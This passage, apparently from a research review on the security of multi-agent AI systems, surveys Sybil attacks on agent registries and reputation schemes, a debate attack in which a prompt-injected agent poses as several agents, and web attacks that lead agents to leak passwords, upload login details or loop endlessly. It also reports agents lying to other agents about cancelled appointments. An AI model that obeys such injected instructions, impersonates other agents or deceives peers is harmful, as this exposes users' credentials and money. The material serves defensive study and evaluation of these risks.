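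*Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a clique of five to ten fake agents that mostly called one another. A ranking based only on how often agents were used gave the clique more weight than any other method tested, while one also based on the quality of their work gave it much less. However, the simulation made the fake agents slightly slower and riskier than the others, which helped the second method.

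ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and reviewing AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its use on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May and counted 173,473 registered agents. Only 3 to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

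The system stopped owners from reviewing their own agents, but they could get around this by opening a second account. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. The researchers flagged 59 to 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated Sybil activity, but they inferred this from the reviewers' behaviour, so some flags may be wrong. Without the flagged reviewers, 16% of the reviewed agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid reviews left.

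An attacker might not even need several accounts, because the standard allows almost any number as a score. To move an average of $n$ scores from $m$ to $\tau$, an attacker can add a single score of

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm.$$

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 scores with an average of 99.9, and one score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. The standard's designers expect other services to filter out unreliable reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such service existed yet.

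Counts of agents can be just as misleading. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. Reid and colleagues cite this as some evidence of fabricated identities. It doesn't show how many agents were fake, because one person may openly run many agents and the researchers may have missed some owners.

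### One agent posing as several in a debate

A compromised agent can pose as several even if no new agent joins the system. Cui and Du (2025) tested this in *MAD-Spear* with four agents that answered questions over three rounds and read one another's answers between rounds. They compromised one agent through a prompt injection in the outside data it read. That agent then wrote its message in the format the software used to separate different agents' answers, so it seemed to come from two agents. Both "agents" gave the same wrong answer with great confidence, and the message presented them as especially powerful and widely recognised.

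The group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.7% on one set of mathematics problems, and from 86.7% to 46.7% on questions about logical fallacies. On two of the mathematics sets, the agents also produced more than three times as much text. The attack still worked when the compromised agent was one of six.

The invented agents may not explain the whole effect. Even if the honest agents counted both of them along with the compromised agent, each side had only three voices. The claims of confidence and authority probably contributed, but the experiment didn't test them separately. The experiment may also have been small, since these accuracies are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each set could have had as few as 15 questions.

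The models date from 2025 or earlier. Cui and Du observed that models trained to reason step by step relied more on their own first answers and resisted the attack better, so current models may be harder to mislead.

Ordinary code could prevent this version of the attack. The software can detect that it has received four messages from four agents, so it could accept only one answer from each and label that answer with its verified sender. An attacker would then have to get extra agents admitted.

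### Limiting the number of identities

In SAGA, a single Provider admits every agent. SAGA's protection against Sybil attacks comes from its rule that only verified humans can register agents, and Syros and colleagues assume that an outside identity service verifies people reliably. They argue that central registration prevents these attacks because each agent must have a unique identifier, but one person could still register a hundred agents under different identifiers. They tested a program that tried to register copies of itself, but not a verified person who registers many agents.

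SAGA also limits contact by agent instead of by owner. If the courier agent's policy allows ten one-time keys for each agent from a certain company, ten agents from that company can get 100 keys, provided the courier agent has enough. The Provider records who owns each agent, so it could set a limit for each owner instead.

Other schemes tie agents to people without relying on a single provider. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents BAID, a system in which an owner proves their legal identity and registers the agent on a blockchain. The agent uses biometric data to check that its operator is its owner, and gives others a cryptographic proof that it is running the registered program. BAID can limit Sybil attacks only if the institutions that verify people give each person a single identity.

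Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues proposed a decentralised scheme in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (October 2026). They assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at almost no cost, so an identifier alone proves little. Their scheme adds fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour, and a signed link to an accountable human. But people can use existing logins or identifiers they created themselves. Unless someone checks these, a fraudster could invent the humans as well as the agents.

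Charging for each identity can deter fakes without checking who anyone is. If every assessor had to pay a $100 deposit, a fraudster would need $800 to run eight fakes. That would deter someone who wanted one $90 refund, but not someone who could decide hundreds of claims. Honest assessors would also have to pay the deposit. If the shop returned all deposits, the fraudster would lose only the use of the money for a while.

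A system can instead use reputation to give new identities less influence. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, gives newcomers a low voting weight until reviewers have approved enough of their work. If a newcomer's vote counts for 0.01 and an established agent's for 1, an attacker needs 701 newcomers to outvote seven established agents. According to the paper, an attacker could create thousands, so the system also needs other protections, such as a limit on how quickly new agents can register.

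*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) bases reputation on payments. Its system rates an unfamiliar seller for a buyer by looking at where else the customers of the buyer's current sellers spend money. A fraudster's accounts can pay one another for little more than the transaction fees, but those payments affect the rating only if the accounts also spend money with the buyer's current sellers.

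In simulated attacks using records of 66 million payments by AI agents, manipulating the ratings shown to 813 buyers cost 20% of what those buyers had spent, about 23 times as much as with a standard recommendation method. At that rate, misleading a buyer who had spent $50 would cost about $10, which is enough to protect small purchases but not large ones. The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't control any of the sellers the buyer already uses.

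Reputation works best when agents can't easily abandon an identity with a bad record. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities. They therefore combine BAID with a separate reputation for each subject an agent works on. So far they have measured the overhead of BAID's proofs in a prototype and tested the reputation system in simulations.

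The table compares the four remedies by what a fraudster would need to get eight votes.

| Remedy | Main assumption | Requirement for eight fake votes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | The provider and its identity service are reliable | Eight verified accounts, or one account if the provider counts agents instead of owners | A working system, but no test of one owner with many agents |
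| Verified owners | Each person can get only one identity | Eight people who lend their identities or have them stolen | A prototype of BAID and formal arguments for the October scheme |
| Deposits | The attack is worth less than it costs | $800 if each deposit is $100 | An economic argument |
| Reputation | Good records are hard to fake | Eight established records, or hundreds of new agents | Simulations, some with real payment data |

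Of these experiments, only Cui and Du's debate measured how fake participants change language models' answers. The other evidence is about registration, reviews, payments or the overhead of cryptography.

### Privacy, power and owners with many agents

To give each owner one vote, a system must identify which agents belong to the same owner, which can expose a lot about people's lives. Syros and colleagues accept that SAGA's Provider may observe information about agents and their traffic. BAID can prove that an owner has passed an identity check without revealing their personal details, but it publishes the link between the owner's blockchain account and their agents. Anyone who discovers whose account it is could find all of that person's registered agents.

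An authority that admits agents can also exclude them. A dominant provider could turn away a competitor's agents, or people who lack official documents. Reid and colleagues point out that the open internet may have no organisation with the standing to issue identities to everyone, and companies have little reason to issue them to agents they don't control.

They compare the missing service to Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt certifies only that someone controls a web address, and one person can control thousands of addresses. A similar service for agents would make impersonation harder but would not prevent Sybil attacks.

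Allowing each owner only one agent would be too strict. The shop already runs three, and might create a hundred subagents on a busy day. Some of the largest holders of ERC-8004 identities were platforms that registered agents for others. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

A better rule would let owners run as many agents as they need, each with its own key and permissions, but give each owner's agents one vote in total. A fraudster could still get around this rule by registering eight companies and claiming a vote for each.

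### Honest agents that make the same mistake

Even if every assessor had a different owner, their votes might not be independent, because five honest companies could all build their assessors on the same model. Reid and colleagues warn that every copy can then have the same flaw, and that on the open internet nobody can verify how widely agents share models.

The earlier figure of 94% for a majority of five assessors, each right 80% of the time, assumed independent mistakes. Suppose instead that 10% of claims contain something that misleads the shared model, such as a doctored photograph, and all five assessors get those claims wrong. On the rest they make independent mistakes and are each right 88.9% of the time, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is now right only 89% of the time, and adding assessors cannot raise this above 90%. If all mistakes were independent,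 a majority of 25 assessors, each right 80% of the time, would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

A shared source, such as a false report from the courier agent, has the same effect even if the assessors run on five different models.

The model fingerprints that Ramil and colleagues propose might reveal when assessors share a model. But an assessor that rents its model from another company would probably need that company's help to produce a fingerprint.

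Cui and Du provide some evidence for mixing models, though it is hard to interpret. Without an attack, their mixed group answered 93.3% of the mathematics problems correctly. They report this as an improvement of about 56% over four agents that all ran on the weaker model, but the stronger model in the mixed group could account for the gain. Under attack, a group that used only a third model, Qwen1.5-32B, fell from 94% to 78% on logical fallacies, a smaller drop than the mixed group's. Because the two groups also used different models, this doesn't show that mixed groups are more vulnerable.

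Reid and colleagues don't measure how often agents with a common model make the same mistakes. The shop could do so by giving two assessors claims it has already settled. If each is wrong on 20% of the claims and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, the correlation between their mistakes is

$$\rho = \frac{0.12 - 0.04}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5.$$

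A standard statistical formula converts $n$ correlated votes into the number of independent votes whose average would be equally reliable:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

If every pair of assessors has a correlation of 0.5, seven honest assessors are equivalent to only 1.75 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to slightly less than two.

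## How far the danger and the defences have been tested

The shop can measure how often its own assessors make the same mistake, but for most other risks it has to rely on published tests. These leave it unclear whether connecting agents creates dangers that a single agent wouldn't face, and whether the published success rates would hold in a working business. Yang and colleagues examined both questions in a September 2026 review of 197 works. Of these, 115 had passed peer review or collected at least ten citations, and the other 82 mostly indicate where the field is heading. They also audited the 44 works whose main purpose was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems.

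### Failures with and without a network

Interaction leaves some failures unchanged. A poisoned product page, for example, might fool the order agent just as often if it worked alone.

Interaction can also amplify a failure by making it more likely, more lasting or more harmful. For example, a lone agent that reads the page and can issue refunds might overpay in one run out of ten, while the shop's team overpays in five because the payment agent acts on what the orchestrator passes on without checking it. The interaction would then account for the four extra overpayments in every ten runs.

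Some failures happen only when agents interact. For example, two agents might keep passing the same complaint back and forth until the shop's computing budget runs out.

To find out whether a team amplifies a failure, researchers have to run the same attack on a single agent. According to Yang and colleagues, this was possible for the failures studied in 21 of the 44 evaluations, but only six did it. The other 15 show that an attack works on a team, but not that the team made the failure worse. Where a single agent couldn't fail in the same way, researchers can keep the team and change its connections, for instance by removing the link between two agents. This comparison was possible in 36 evaluations, including some of the 21, and 12 made it.

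### One web agent against a team of seven

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, August 2026) compared a single agent with a team of seven on the same web tasks, a kind of comparison that most of these works lack. The team had one dispatcher, one agent that looked after the user's passwords, and five specialists in areas such as shopping, research and files. The single agent and the team used the same model, browser and overall set of tools. All the agents were honest, and the attacker controlled only web content.

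In the fake login attack, the user asked the system to reply to an email and look at the product link in it. The link led to a page that imitated Amazon's login form at a different web address. The attack succeeded if the attacker received the user's real Amazon password.

In the false repair attack, an online shop showed an error at the checkout. The user had told the agent to search for known fixes if anything went wrong, and the attacker had posted one on a forum. This fix was to save the details of the user's current login to a file and upload them to the attacker's site.

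The delegation loop attack worked only on the team of agents. A fake review site asked the shopping agent for its role and required a second agent to verify the visit. A second site then told the research agent to hand a task back to the shopping agent. The shopping agent was still waiting for the research agent, and the software crashed.

The researchers ran each attack 36 times on each combination of model and system. A third of the runs used ordinary instructions, a third added safety instructions, and a third made the agents plan before acting. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

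| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, team | False repair, one agent | False repair, team | Delegation loop, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% | 50% |

These results show all three effects of interaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed the password every time, whether alone or in a team, so interaction made no difference. GPT-5.4 revealed it 11% of the time alone and 69% of the time in a team. Interaction also created a new failure, the delegation loop.

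Averaged over the four models, using a team raised the success rate from 77% to 90% for the fake login and from 48% to 62% for the false repair. The effect varied widely between models, and some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. For the false repair with GPT-5.4, the gap between 58% and 67% is a difference of only three runs.

GPT-5.2 resisted the false repair better in a team because of a mistake, not because it had become more careful. Malla and Siby read the logs of failed attacks on teams that used the two GPT models, and in 22 of 26 cases an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a necessary tool. The same mistake would also stop legitimate work.

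Teams are probably in more danger because each agent sees only part of the information. The agent that uploads the file may no longer have any indication that it contains login details or that the idea came from a stranger's forum post. Safety instructions also helped single agents more, stopping the false repair completely for three of the four models working alone but only one of the four in a team.

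The experiment is good evidence that a network can add danger, but it covers only one team design, in which any specialist could ask any other for help. The delegation loop also depends on how CrewAI, the framework used, handles unfinished tasks. Another framework might keep working despite the loop or stop it sooner.

### What an attack success rate counts

Thirteen of the 44 evaluations calculated an attack success rate, but Yang and colleagues found that the rates measured different things. Suppose researchers test the shop's system 20 times and send five malicious messages in each run. The agents obey 30 of the 100 messages. At least one agent obeys in 12 of the runs, and the payment agent sends money in three. The success rate is 30% if each message is counted separately, 60% if a run counts when any agent obeys, and 15% if a run counts only when money is sent. A reader who compared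 one paper's 60% with another's 15% could wrongly conclude that the second system was safer.

The reviewers recommend including the unit in a metric's name, such as "per-message" or "per-run", and reporting a rate for each stage of an attack that spreads. A single final rate doesn't show whether the attack failed at the first agent or the last. Twenty of the evaluations recorded the full course of each run, but only one of those, Agent-BOM, also mapped which events depended on which. Without such a map, it is hard to tell which agent passed the attack on.

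A success rate also needs to be compared with normal operation, because agents often fail without an attacker. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked agents with different owners to schedule a meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants. With five assistants in a group chat, agents running on GPT-5.4 booked a suitable time in six runs out of ten. When one assistant's agent kept making excuses, they succeeded in one out of ten. The second result alone might suggest that the attacker caused a 90% failure rate, although 40% of runs failed without an attacker. When the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8, the excuses reduced the success rate from 80% to 50%.

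### Differences between tests and real systems

In 42 of the 44 evaluations, the same agents took part throughout. The other two let agents create new ones, but only to a limited extent and under a single administrator. The shop, by contrast, creates subagents every day and hires outside agents it has never dealt with. The evaluations therefore provide little evidence about how a hostile agent gets into a system, how trust in it changes over time, or how to remove it, all of which Sybil attacks depend on.

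Of the 44 evaluations, ten used deception games or negotiations, and many others used invented tasks with fixed roles. Twelve gave no information about the models they tested, so readers can't tell how out of date those results are. Only 18 of the 44 gave the exact number of agents.

Yang and colleagues found that researchers tested recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* notes that security tests may have to run longer to catch relapses like the one in Emergence World 2, where an agent returned to the attacker's link almost two days later.

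A test can also mislead if attacks are more common in it than in real use. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker for agent cards that uses a language model as the judge. They inserted attacks into real cards, and the best judge caught 97% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1.7% of harmless cards. But only one of the 310 cards they found on the public web was clearly malicious. If that proportion is typical, the checker would raise about five false alarms for every malicious card it caught.

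The choice of judge model matters even more. On a separate set of invented cards, the best of nine models caught 92.3% of the attacks and the worst caught 25.8%. A company that copied the design but used a cheaper model might catch far fewer attacks than the best model did.

### Attackers who adapt

Most tests use attacks written in advance, but a real attacker could study the defence and try again. Chugh and colleagues give an idea of how much adapting an attack can matter. In one attack, an agent falsely told another that an appointment had been cancelled, to free up the slot. The researchers refined the attack on agents that all used GPT-5.4, and it succeeded in every run. When they reused it on a mixed group that included Claude Opus 4.8, it succeeded in only 20 to 30% of runs. Opus may be harder to fool, but the researchers think the main reason is that they hadn't refined the attack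 for that group.

Yang and colleagues don't count how many evaluations let the attacker adapt. At least three of the defences for language-model agents have faced an attacker that did. The warning about mind viruses remained effective and Cowpox limited a second outbreak, but trust scores based only on test questions did more harm than good.

Other defences have faced weaker tests. Ju and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues tested training, voting methods and signing checks, but didn't revise their attacks to get past these defences. The defences' success rates are therefore best read as upper limits.

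This matters less for signatures and nonces, because an attacker can't defeat them with better wording. The attacker can still corrupt what an agent reads before it signs.

### Defences on models from 2026

Only some of the defences have been tested on models released in 2026. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL with GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and Lee and colleagues tested SAC with GPT-5.6 Sol. Malla and Siby tested safety instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Peigné and colleagues' vaccines and Paul and Nandy's signed messages have been tested only on models from 2024 or earlier. None of the three tests with adaptive attackers used one of the strongest models of 2026.

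Newer models can make a defence hard to evaluate. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the multi-CaMeL study even without the defence, so the test couldn't show whether the defence helped.

But a newer model isn't necessarily safe in a team. The delegation loop succeeded in half of the runs with GPT-5.4. Safety instructions cut the loop's success rate from 100% to 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only from 58% to 42% with GPT-5.4, so the shop would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

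### How many agents sign their requests

Dalugoda argued for authentication using the figure of one signing agent in 30, which comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to 31 December 2025 and asked the developers for corrections. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six of the 30 made their traffic look like that of an ordinary Chrome browser.

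These signatures are on requests to websites. They let an online shop confirm that a visit came from ChatGPT Agent, but they don't show whether agents sign the messages they send one another, and the index gives no figure for that. A2A was still uncommon. Six of the 30 agents supported it, all of them business platforms, while 20 supported MCP.

The figure of one in 30 dates from the end of 2025. Signing has probably spread since then, though there seems to be no newer count. Fingerprint's *Robodex*, an undated directory of bots and agents, labels at least two others, HenryAgent and Instinct, as signed. Web Bot Auth, described in Xu and Li's *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), lets websites check signed requests against a list of registered public keys. The internet company Cloudflare also runs a programme that recognises signed agents.

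Xu and Li add that these systems confirm only the identity that an agent's operator has registered. A script that uses no language model would pass the same check if it had the right key.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

None of the best-known incidents is a clear example of an attacker's instructions spreading through several agents in a company's working system and causing damage there. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they studied. Most involved browser agents and prompt injection, which can harm a user without reaching a second agent.

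Other evidence comes close. Pillar Security's attack on Google's agents and Mohiuddin's protocol pivoting involved real organisations' systems, but both were demonstrations by researchers. The most prominent self-spreading campaign on Moltbook soon faded. According to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), Reuters reported in September 2026 that agents had left messages for one another on a public wiki.

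The AI companies' own findings also come from simulations. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had found prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, but that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools. The company plans to train future models to resist them. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents*, Papadopoulos and colleagues consider mind viruses a real but currently limited risk.

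Yang and colleagues warn that a weakness in a controlled test may not be common in real systems. But the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because many companies would struggle to notice one. For 12 of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no way for customers to monitor use, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. If a planted instruction passed between agents like these, the customer might see only the final answer.
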